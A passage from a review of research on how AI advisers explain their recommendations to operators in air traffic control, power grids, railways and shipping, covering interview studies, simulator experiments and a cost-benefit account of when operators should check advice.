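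He argues for matching mainly when a new adviser is introduced, because controllers won't use it until they trust it and can't come to trust it without using it. Westin and colleagues suggest that an adviser could start by imitating the controller and gradually move towards better solutions, acting as a trainer. They did not test this. Each step would also be an update of the kind Bansal and colleagues studied, and would make the controller's best guide to the adviser, "it does what I would do", less accurate. Unless the system announced the changes, the controller would discover them through advice that no longer made sense.

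## What operators in control rooms need explained, and when

Operators have questions when advice makes no sense to them. For example, an air traffic controller who expected to turn flight B but sees an advisory to turn flight A may want to know what is wrong with turning B, or whether the adviser is using data the controller has missed. Designers often start with the explanations their software can produce and ask controllers about them only at the end. Fennedy and colleagues argue that researchers should start by finding out why controllers would want an explanation.

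### Five questions about one advisory

Operators' questions about advice mostly take one of five forms. The answers in the table continue the invented conflict between flights A and B.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Why this? | A and B will pass 2.1 nautical miles apart. The turn increases this to 9.7. |
| Why not my plan? | Turning B would bring it within 4 nautical miles of flight C. |
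| What happens if I accept? | A flies about 2 nautical miles further and meets no other traffic. |
| What did it take into account that I did not? | Flight C, which enters the sector in three minutes. |
| How sure is it? | Depending on the wind, A and B will pass between 1 and 3.5 nautical miles apart. |

Some of these questions are more about the traffic than the adviser. A what-if probe can show what happens if the controller accepts the turn, even if nobody can explain how the adviser found it. One controller in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted a button that would show the outcome of accepting an advisory. Another wanted a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. A controller who learns about flight C this way can find it on the screen and judge the danger independently.

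The question about certainty is the hardest to answer well. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, describe a planned assistant for grid operators that would attach confidence levels to its alerts. They also mention a competition that scored grid-control software partly on whether it warned the operator when it could not solve a problem. Confidence levels help only if they are accurate, which means that advice marked as 90% certain should be right nine times out of ten.

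A common way to explain a machine-learning output is to list the inputs that most influenced it. This answers "Why this?", but often in a form that operators cannot use. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project, ARTIMATION, that displayed the factors behind a predicted take-off delay as coloured bars. Air traffic controllers preferred one of three versions, but criticised them all because they could not see how the chosen factors mattered to their work.

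### Why this and not that

A contrastive explanation gives the reason an adviser recommended one option rather than another. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, so an answer can focus on the difference and leave out most of the causes. For a controller, the alternative is often their own plan.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built explanations of this kind for collision avoidance at sea in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* Their system proposes a manoeuvre, and a human supervisor either approves it or takes over the ship. The system carries out approved manoeuvres itself, so it is not strictly an adviser, but the supervisor has to judge its proposals just as someone receiving advice would.

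The researchers call the proposed manoeuvre the fact and the alternative the foil. Their planning software gives each possible manoeuvre seven penalties, for things such as collision risk, breaches of the collision rules and changes of course or speed, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the proposal, it selects the penalty on which the fact does better than the foil by the largest margin.

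Suppose the software proposes a turn to the right, but the officer would have slowed down. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out three penalties that are equal for both options:

| Penalty for | Turning right (fact) | Slowing down (foil) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 15 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving the planned course | 6 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned speed | 0 | 5 |
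| Total | 10 | 23 |

The largest advantage of turning right is 11 points for collision risk. Points mean little to a ship's officer, so the software replaces them with a quantity officers use, here the distance at which the ships will pass. The explanation might read, "Turning right keeps 900 metres from the other ship, compared with 400 for slowing down."

This explanation is short because it gives a single reason, but it omits the proposal's disadvantages. The software picks that reason only from penalties on which its proposal does better, so the explanation can never include the fact that turning right takes the ship off its course. The researchers' display lists each option's course and speed separately, so a supervisor can find this out, but only by looking for it.

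The foil also has to be a manoeuvre that the software has tested. This planner tests only constant changes of course and speed. If the officer intended to slow down first and turn later, the software has no score for that plan, and the most useful answer to "Why not my plan?" would be that the software had not tested it. The comparison also cannot reveal missing data. If the software has failed to detect a fishing boat, neither score accounts for it.

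Four experienced marine officers each tried the explanations in four simulated encounters. The researchers chose the alternatives for them. The officers' feedback suggested that the explanations helped them understand what the system was trying to achieve, especially when several ships were involved, but could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest giving such explanations on request or only in certain situations. This is early feedback on a prototype from only four participants.

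### Eight controllers and eleven goals

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed their eight licensed controllers by video call, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers came from four countries and averaged 7.8 years of experience, and three were also instructors. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another.

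They then presented eleven goals that a controller might have in this situation, in a different random order for each person. They had adapted the goals from a framework that other researchers had developed with examples such as estimating house prices and predicting diabetes. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the AI's support and why, whether they would need an explanation, and if so, what it should contain. Nine of the goals produced these answers:

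| Controller's goal | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Explain the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Understand different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Learn from the advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Adjust the advice slightly | 4 of 8 |
| Balance several objectives | 4 of 8 |
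| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Follow advice that matches their own view | None, but 1 on request |

The other two goals were to check that the advice was safe and to detect bias, such as a system dealing with higher aircraft before equally urgent lower ones. Fennedy and colleagues report a strong need for explanations for both goals. One controller wondered whether a system might put higher aircraft first because they fly faster, which would make this a sensible rule instead of a bias.

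All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own view, and seven saw no need for an explanation of it. Skipping the explanation saves time, but if the controller and the adviser have both missed the same aircraft, their agreement gives the controller no reason to ask for an explanation.

Controllers who doubted the system were not much more interested in explanations. Five thought explanations unnecessary in that case, and one said that controllers who distrusted the system would probably be sceptical of any explanation. Another disagreed and wanted explanations to become comfortable with the system. These answers suggest that explanations may do little to persuade someone who already distrusts the system, and that they may first need to see it perform well.

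Controllers were evenly divided on whether they wanted an explanation for advice they disagreed with. One said an explanation could completely change their decision, because the AI might have found an error in their assessment. Another said they would not need a reason for advice they had already rejected. Reading the explanation would also delay the controller's own solution.

The counts describe these eight controllers better than they describe the profession. The researchers recruited volunteers online, and even with a random sample, a result of seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 47% and almost 100%. The controllers also had no real system in front of them, so they could ask for explanations freely. In a busy sector, asking would take attention away from other aircraft.

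### Why the least important goals needed the most explanation

After discussing the goals, the controllers ranked them by importance. Checking safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, followed by deciding whether to trust the system (3.25) and balancing several objectives (3.5). Reports (9.25) and explaining a decision to a supervisor (9.5) came last, even though these were the goals that almost everyone needed an explanation for.

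The ranking is uncertain, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the goals (p = 0.098). The result corresponds to an agreement of 0.20 among the controllers, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while eight people ranking at random would average about 0.13.

The pattern, if it is real, is less contradictory than it looks, because the controllers ranked how important each goal was, not how important an explanation was for reaching it. A report has to include the rationale for a decision, so a controller who followed advice cannot write a complete report without knowing the reason for that advice. Controllers therefore need explanations for reporting even if they regard it as paperwork better suited to managers.

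Operators also have time to read reports, and reports affect who gets blamed. Some controllers liked the idea of the AI writing the report in a way that protected them, but insisted that it include their own point of view. Protection from blame is a strong reason to want an explanation, but it has little to do with making a better decision.

The safety goal concerned how close the aircraft would come and how large the margin would be. A controller can read these figures in seconds and compare them with the radar. Some comments about safety concerned the longer term, such as wanting to prevent another unsafe advisory. So a controller who puts safety first might still want only those two numbers during the conflict and the full reasons later.

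Designers who decide what to build by counting the requests in such interviews will build a tool for writing reports. Operators can usually wait until the next day for a reason they need in a report, but a fact missing during a conflict can contribute to a collision.

### What controllers asked for in the Toulouse workshops

For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), from French institutions and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, gave controllers something to look at. They held three workshops in Toulouse in 2023 and 2024 with eight expert controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. The experts were all instructors with more than 15 years of experience.

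The workshops were about CODA, an assistant for routine tasks such as simple coordination with other sectors, but not for resolving conflicts. In one mode, it recommends who should take on a task and waits for the controller to confirm. In a more active mode, it goes beyond advising and takes over suitable tasks unless the controller objects.

The controllers wanted to see what the assistant was doing and to know what its labels meant. One complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". They did not ask for longer or more frequent explanations, and they said they would not use a system if checking it took up the time it saved. For displays of a controller's mental state, they preferred a single word such as "fatigue", with details available on request, to a continuous readout.

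The researchers turned this feedback into five questions that the display should answer whenever the assistant proposes or makes a change: what changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it. A short notice appears automatically, and a separate panel shows further reasons on request. For example, the notice might attribute a proposal to high predicted traffic without explaining how the software predicted it.

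Controllers repeatedly complained about having too little time. The prototype gave them five seconds to cancel a change in the more active mode, which they called much too short. They suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to see upcoming mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because these changes affected their plans, and found three minutes uncomfortable. Even a clear explanation of a change is of little use if it arrives after the controller has made other plans.

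The main finding from both the workshops and Fennedy and colleagues' interviews was that controllers at work prefer short explanations they can ask for. But only two controllers reviewed the final design, and the researchers did not measure whether it improved understanding or performance. Needs may also differ for conflict advice, where a mistake is more dangerous than in the tasks CODA handles.

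### Power grids, railways and ships

Air traffic controllers have described their needs in more detail than grid engineers or train dispatchers. The main research on the other two groups comes from AI4REALNET, a European project that runs until March 2027. Its partners include grid and railway companies and NAV Portugal, which runs Portuguese air traffic control. Mussi and colleagues based their account of the three sectors on scenarios that industrial partners analysed in a joint workshop. The project's account of operators' needs therefore comes mostly from their employers and from researchers.

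The project has not yet filled this gap with measurements. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering the year to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios and methods for measuring operators' workload and trust, but reports no results from operators. Bessa writes in *AINETUS* that the partners planned to combine the parts of their grid assistant at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026.

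| Workplace | Time to decide | Cost of a bad decision | Ways to check advice | Needs that operators or designers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Minutes for a conflict | Loss of separation or a collision | Radar, what-if probe, colleagues | Operators: safety margins, relevant traffic, short reasons on request |
| Power grid | Until an overloaded line disconnects, or longer for problems foreseen in advance | Overloads that can spread and cause a blackout | Simulation | Designers: several plans, confidence levels, fewer separate screens |
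| Railway | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise up to a few hours | Delays that spread to other trains | Traffic displays, staff with local knowledge | Designers: reasons for changes, limits of the system |
| Ship's bridge | Minutes in a close encounter | Collision or grounding | Radar, electronic chart, lookout | Operators: reliability with faulty data and in a series of encounters |

**Power grids.** A grid engineer can test the adviser's proposal in the same simulation they use for their own ideas. The simulation shows what would happen if they accepted the proposal, so they don't have to rely on the adviser's explanation for that. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues expect fast AI advice to leave operators more time for such checks.

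A simulation is less helpful for answering "Why not my plan?" when several plans would work. In an AI4REALNET prototype, a warning about a line loaded to 112% comes with two recommendations, to change the connections at a substation or to reduce a generator's output by 3 megawatts. Both might relieve the line, but they can differ in cost and in what happens if another line fails, so the engineer needs to see them compared on these points. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in service at a transmission operator, which also offers several plans for relieving congestion.

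Grid engineers already divide their attention between many screens and programs, and they have to work out for themselves which alarms belong to the same problem. Another window of explanations could make this harder, so an explanation on the grid map that connects the advice to the alarm may be more useful than a fuller one elsewhere.

On railways, a bad rescheduling decision should not cause a collision, because the signalling system works independently of the adviser. This gives a dispatcher more freedom to accept a plan without fully understanding it. But a bad plan may cause delays an hour later in another region, and the dispatcher may never connect them with the plan.

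People other than the dispatcher also need the reason. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes how dispatchers at the German rail infrastructure company monitor long sections of line and coordinate, usually by telephone, with the signal setters who set the routes. With the proposed assistant, signal setters would receive decisions digitally and call only when their better local knowledge raised a question. A signal setter might know, for instance, that passengers need longer than usual to leave a crowded train. To answer, the dispatcher would have to know whether the adviser's plan depended on a shorter stop.

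**Ships.** *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) analysed 66 completed surveys from seafarers and nautical students, about half of whom were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents judged pictures of two traffic situations, first without help and then with an assistant's recommendation and scores for the importance of speed and rudder. The assistant was simulated, and its advice was always correct.

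Most respondents found its output easy to understand, but few changed what they intended to do. Most had already judged the situations as the researchers expected and had little reason to change their minds, so the result does not show that the explanations failed. The survey resembles the case in which the controllers studied by Fennedy and colleagues saw no need for an explanation.

The written comments are more informative. Respondents worried about failed sensors and false GPS signals, and asked whether the assistant could handle a series of encounters instead of one at a time. Importance scores for speed and rudder address neither concern. An officer who fears a false position needs to know where the position came from and whether it matches the radar.

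These answers come from ships' crews. Staff who monitor traffic from the shore may have different needs, since they cannot look out of the bridge window to check. Nuclear plants are even harder to compare with ships, because the simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning measured how licensed crews performed with automated procedures, not what they would want explained.

### Training, live decisions and later review

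The same advisory can call for different explanations at different times. All eight controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study considered explanations very important in their training. Their instructors would pause a simulation to point at the radar and answer questions, and go over the session afterwards. Instructors often explained the same situation differently, and one controller said that explaining an expert skill to a beginner was like explaining how to walk.

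An adviser could support this kind of training by comparing a trainee's solution with its own. Trainees have time to ask follow-up questions and can try the rejected option to see what happens. They should also learn to predict the adviser during training, because a controller who knows that it ignores military airspace does not need a reminder with every advisory.

Trainees and experts probably want different explanations. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines workers' needs from AI in general, reports that the same explanation can slow experts down and still be too brief for trainees. A display that lets users open further detail could serve both, but trainees would have to recognise what they do not know.

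During live work, reading an explanation takes a controller's attention away from the traffic. If a controller receives 12 advisories an hour and spends 20 seconds on each explanation, reading takes four minutes. Opening only every fourth explanation reduces this to one minute. The controllers in both air traffic studies preferred to choose for themselves which explanations to open, and one wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert.

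Jose and colleagues' software is meant to gain this time by simulating the ship's movement in five-second steps until the planner would first change course or speed. It then explains that future decision before the supervisor has to make it. The explanation depends on the other ships doing what the software predicts.

Operators ask for explanations when something puzzles them, so they won't ask about a wrong advisory that looks right. The display should therefore automatically show facts that could reveal such an error, for example that the wind data is two hours old. The reasons for choosing one turn over another can be available on request.

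Explanations can be much more detailed in a later review. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted explanations alongside a replay of the radar picture, because a sentence such as "turn left" means little without the traffic around it. Two of them preferred to wait until after the shift to learn why the adviser had treated similar conflicts differently. One of the two said that during live work they would choose a solution that colleagues could easily accept.

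A review also requires the adviser's original inputs and software version. If engineers update the adviser after a controller has followed an advisory, an explanation generated after the update may give a reason that had no part in the original advice. The safe course is to store the reason with the advisory, along with what the controller could see on the screen.

### Operators, supervisors, investigators and developers

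Mussi and colleagues argue that operators may not need to understand an adviser's algorithms, provided that its actions ensure safety. That condition can't be taken for granted, since operators have a veto precisely because the advice may be unsafe. But the argument is sound for the internal workings of a learned model, which would not help an air traffic controller decide whether to turn an aircraft.

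A shift supervisor decides whether to keep using the adviser and how many staff the sector needs. To do this, the supervisor needs to know whether the advice has become less reliable since a storm began, or whether controllers are rejecting most of it. The supervisor needs to know why the adviser recommended a particular turn mainly when a controller has to justify that turn.

Investigators have to reconstruct what happened, including whether the controller had a fair chance to notice an error. Their needs can conflict with the controller's. An account the AI writes to protect the controller may leave out a warning the controller overlooked, so investigators need the stored data as well as the AI's account.

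Developers look for patterns across many advisories. For example, the controllers asked whether the system favours higher aircraft. A single controller sees too few comparable conflicts to answer this, and explanations of individual advisories could make each choice look reasonable even if the overall pattern is unfair. A developer can compare thousands of cases and tell controllers the result.

Fennedy and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also learn from controllers' reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. A log that records only "rejected" does not show whether the suggested turn was unsafe, unnecessary or merely inconvenient. A controller might reject it because they are still waiting for a pilot to confirm an earlier instruction, which the adviser cannot detect. Asking for the reason during the conflict would add to the controller's workload, so it is better to ask in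 the review afterwards.

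## What explanations do to operators' decisions

Air traffic controllers say they want short explanations on request, but that does not show whether such explanations improve their decisions. An explanation can help an operator find a mistake in the advice, or it can make the mistake look reasonable.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that the advice is right, and L the loss from acting on it when it is wrong. A check costs c in time and attention, measured in the same units as L, and catches an error with probability d if there is one. An operator who never checks loses (1 − p) × L per advisory on average. One who always checks loses (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L, plus c. Checking therefore pays when

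(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, a check catches 60% of errors, and an operator loses 100 points for each uncaught error and 2 for each check. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 points, one more than the operator loses by making it. Over 1,000 advisories, 50 of them wrong, an operator who never checks loses 5,000 points. One who always checks catches 30 of the errors and loses 2,000 points for the other 20 and 2,000 for the checks, a total of 4,000.

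The margin is small enough that if the adviser were right 97% of the time, a check would be worth only 1.8 points and an operator could sensibly stop checking. But where an error could cause a collision, the loss L far outweighs the effort of glancing at the radar. If L were 100,000 points, a check would be worth 6 points even if the adviser were wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

An average can also hide where checking matters. The adviser in the storm example was right in 97.5% of ordinary cases and 60% of storm cases. With the original values of d, L and c, a check is worth 24 points in a storm but only 1.5 points in ordinary weather, which is less than c.

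The formula leaves out the harm a check can do by leading an operator to reject good advice. If this happened in 5% of cases where the advice was right, and each rejection lost 20 points, the average loss would be 0.95 points per advisory, which would cancel almost all of the one-point gain.

An explanation can improve the result by raising d or lowering c:

| Explanation | d | c | Value of a check | Gain from checking |
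|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reveals more of the adviser's errors | 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Puts the figures needed for a check beside the aircraft | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Long text that reveals few errors | 0.65 | 3.5 | 3.25 | −0.25 |

An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing changes the operator's estimate of p, but not d or c. An operator who comes to believe that the adviser is right 98% of the time will value a check at 1.2 points, although it is still worth 3. The operator will then stop checking and follow more wrong advice. The same explanation could help someone who had been rejecting good advice, so a rise in reliance alone does not show whether an explanation helped or harmed.

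### Controllers who preferred the plainest display

ARTIMATION, the European project that explained take-off delays with coloured bars, also tested explanations of advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses a genetic algorithm to create many sets of flight paths. The software scores each set by how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller has to give. It then keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats.

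The researchers compared three ways of presenting the result:

- The plain display, which they called the black box, showed the recommended paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added what the software had explored, with safe paths in green and conflicting ones in red. A controller could see how long each turn could wait.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after a delay.

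Of the 21 participants, about half were experts, mostly instructors, and the rest were students about to finish their training. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use.

All 11 experts said in interviews that they preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it, three chose the heat map, and one chose the storyboard. In the questionnaires, participants understood the advice better with the plain display than with the storyboard, and found the plain display more acceptable than either alternative. Their trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

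The paper's average ratings are less useful because they may come from a different group than its statistical tests. The averages are consistent with nine respondents, not 21, and *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test with nine controllers.

Participants expected the two richer displays to take longer to analyse and so increase their workload. They also warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar. Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when a controller has very little time to decide.

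The experiment is evidence that these explanations raised c in the formula. It provides little evidence about d, because the paper does not report whether participants drew better solutions with one display than another, or how they responded to advice known to be wrong. The workload findings come from interviews, not measurements.

One comment suggests that the heat map might have helped with errors. Participants pointed out that it let controllers allow for factors the software might not have considered, such as turbulence. A controller who knew about a storm could look for another green area, whereas the plain display showed only one path.

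The students said more often than the experts that advice differing from their own solution made them doubt themselves. The experts tended to assume that their own solution was best until they were shown a better one. A convincing explanation of bad advice could therefore be more dangerous for students than for experts, although students may also learn more from explanations.

### Reliable advice before reasons

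Spanish operational staff in TAPAS, another European project, were similarly unenthusiastic about detailed explanations. Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two prototypes in separate three-day simulation exercises, which they report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

The first prototype helped flow managers, who make sure a day in advance that no sector will receive more traffic than its controllers can handle. The software proposed delaying some flights on the ground and displayed its reasons for each flight as a decision tree, a branching series of tests. The flow managers considered the explanations appropriate but found some of them hard to access. They wanted to know how many flights the plan would affect, how much delay it would save and what it would do to each sector. During operations, they had no use for details such as the steps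 the software took to reach its plan.

These managers already use an automatic system that assigns delays without explaining them, and they trust it because it solves the problem. This fits Lee and See's account, in which a good record is one basis for trust. But a good record does little to help them recognise when the system is wrong.

The second prototype advised controllers on conflicts and had no separate explanation component. It showed which aircraft were involved, when the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would come and which instructions were most likely to resolve it. The controllers thought this was enough for the time they had. They tended to accept instructions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as the instructions solved the conflict.

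The information first appeared on a second screen. The team later moved it onto the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because they did not want to look away from the traffic. Moving the information makes checking easier, even though the content stays the same.

Valle and colleagues conclude that operators need solutions they can trust and a view of the consequences more than explanations. Training was the exception, but even there users stopped examining the explanations once they understood the system's approach. José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated the project, similarly argues in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* that very detailed explanations eventually become too complex to add value, so users have to trust the logic behind the advice.

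That is a reasonable description of an operator's position, but if a controller cannot verify a class of advice in the time available, the people who test and approve the software have to establish that the advice is good enough.

The TAPAS results consist of questionnaires, observations and discussions, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. In some runs the team made the conflict software malfunction, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. But the software was carrying out its own decisions in those runs, so the test did not show whether controllers would notice bad advice that seemed plausible.

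### Showing the state of the system

Operators also have to understand automation that is already running, and transparency has a better record there. An interlock, for instance, blocks an action until certain conditions hold, so a pump might not start while a valve is closed. An operator who tries to start the pump and sees nothing happen may suspect that it is broken. If the display shows the interlock, the operator can see the real cause at a glance.

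*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. The first two made interlocks, controllers and other automation of individual components more visible, and the crews' performance appeared to improve. In the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, the researchers did not find the same benefit.

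The separate displays may have contributed to the difference, since they gave the crews something else to watch. Software that works through a procedure is also harder to follow than an interlock, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle from components to software that acts more like a member of the crew. An adviser on conflicts or grid congestion is more like such software than like an interlock.

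Results from ships are more encouraging for complex software. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study covered sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they revealed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

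More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. In complex traffic, it also maintained their comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans.

A display may therefore take a navigator longer to read without adding to mental workload. The extra time may not matter on open water, but it leaves a controller who has four and a half minutes to check the turn for flight A with less time to ask the pilot or look for another solution. The navigators were also interpreting information rather than deciding whether to follow advice, so it is unclear whether their better awareness would lead to better decisions.

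### More accurate or only more compliant

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised the system. About half of the experiments concerned military tasks, two came from civil aviation, and one came from the nuclear industry.

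*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and also improved situation awareness. Wickens worked on both papers. Rajabiyazdi's separate analysis of ten studies, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. That result makes a large general benefit less certain, though it does not show that transparency has no effect.

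Sargent and colleagues also found that people depended more on transparent automation. This makes the accuracy result harder to interpret, because people who follow a good adviser more often become more accurate even if they are no better at recognising its errors. Experiments are more informative when they report responses to right and wrong advice separately.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one such experiment. The 131 participants, all students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. An adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. On half of the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had made its calculations, which conditions it had included and how it predicted they would affect both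 plans.

With this information, participants accepted more of the good advice and became better overall at distinguishing it from bad advice. They also made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. The extra information seems to have made checking easier and more effective in this task, because participants could compare the adviser's account with the conditions on the map and see whether any were missing.

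Earlier studies with the same kind of task were less reassuring. In two of them, the benefit came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, transparency increased automation bias and made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. People may see a detailed calculation and assume someone has already checked it.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) directly measured how much participants checked the automation. Transparency reduced checking and saved participants time on risky missions, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if participants could learn as much from a shorter check, but not if they had merely become more confident, because a longer check might catch the next error.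 On high-risk missions, participants checked more and rejected more of the bad advice, as they should under the formula when L is larger.

Time pressure makes advice harder to check. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time. A display that works well in a quiet sector may therefore not be enough to keep a controller's judgement accurate at peak traffic.

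Telling people to check more carefully does not seem to help either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested feedback that told participants when their trust was inappropriate and asked them to take their time and examine the display. The feedback did not improve their decisions, although transparency did. The instruction may have made them check harder, but it gave them no better way to find an error.

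Pharmer and colleagues explained the adviser before the task began. In their first experiment, 72 students steered a ship away from a collision with help from an adviser that was right in 87.5% of the cases requiring a turn. They had been told that it considered safety, efficiency and the rules for ships. Participants followed the advice more often than in an earlier experiment, and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the adviser, which had not considered the rules before. The students may have accepted its advice more readily because the advice now followed rules they had learned, an effect closer to strategic conformance than to explanation.

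### Confidence levels that change the answer, not the check

Experiments have not shown a reliable benefit from giving operators an adviser's confidence, although the formula suggests it should be useful, since it could direct their checks to the cases where errors are most likely.

In the uncrewed vehicle study, half of the participants received a confidence level, "somewhat" or "highly" confident, with each recommendation. When the level was lower, they took longer and rejected more bad advice, but also more good advice. Overall, they did no better than participants who received no confidence levels. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in their second ship experiment.

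Pilots did something similar in a 2006 study of advice on icing. Those who saw changing confidence levels were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many of them always disagreed with low-confidence advice. They should have checked it instead, because some of it was right.

An overall accuracy figure gives operators even less information about the case at hand. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer detection task in which participants who learned the AI's accuracy relied on it too much and performed worse.

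### Explanations that people could not verify

Computer scientists have mostly studied a different kind of explanation, in which a machine-learning system justifies a single answer to a member of the public. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging whether reviews were positive and answering law school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

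The uninformative explanation in the formula has the same effect. Highlighted words in a review may show what the AI reacted to, but readers still have to judge the review themselves, and they now have the explanation to read as well.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much they relied on wrong answers. A path drawn through a large maze is a good explanation because checking whether it crosses a wall is much easier than finding a path.

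The central argument of Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that few explanations do. A path through a maze is one of the rare solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Conflict resolution in air traffic control is partly like this. A controller can quickly check whether a proposed turn keeps two aircraft apart, but not so easily whether it is the best turn for the whole sector.

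In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The 2026 study *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly found no improvement in people's ability to override wrong advice.

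Comparing the operator and software together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. An adviser could help a control room considerably and still fail it, because the software might in theory have done better without the operator. But using the software without the operator is not an option if it lacks the controller's information or nobody has approved it to act alone.

### Why the results differ

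Human factors research often finds that transparency helps, while research on AI explanations often finds that it does not. Expertise may explain the difference. A controller knows what 5 nautical miles looks like on the radar and can check a claim about separation in seconds, but a member of the public lacks the knowledge to check claims about law school questions that way.

But expertise cannot explain the whole pattern. The students choosing uncrewed vehicles benefited from transparency, while the expert controllers in ARTIMATION preferred to do without it. The kind of information seems to matter more than expertise. The students could compare the adviser's inputs with a map, and the navigators saw planned actions in relation to traffic they understood. Highlighted words or coloured bars are reasons produced for an answer, and operators may have nothing on the screen to compare them with.

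The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Information added | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurter and colleagues | Expert and student controllers | Options the software had explored | Preferences, ratings, brain activity |
| Valle and colleagues | Flow managers and controllers | Reasons, or details of the conflict | Ratings, comments, observations |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Navigators | Plans, reasoning and inputs | Awareness, workload, time |
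| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Students | Calculations and predicted effects | Right and wrong advice accepted, time, workload |
| Bansal, Wu and colleagues | Lay people | Reasons for one answer | Accuracy, right and wrong answers accepted |

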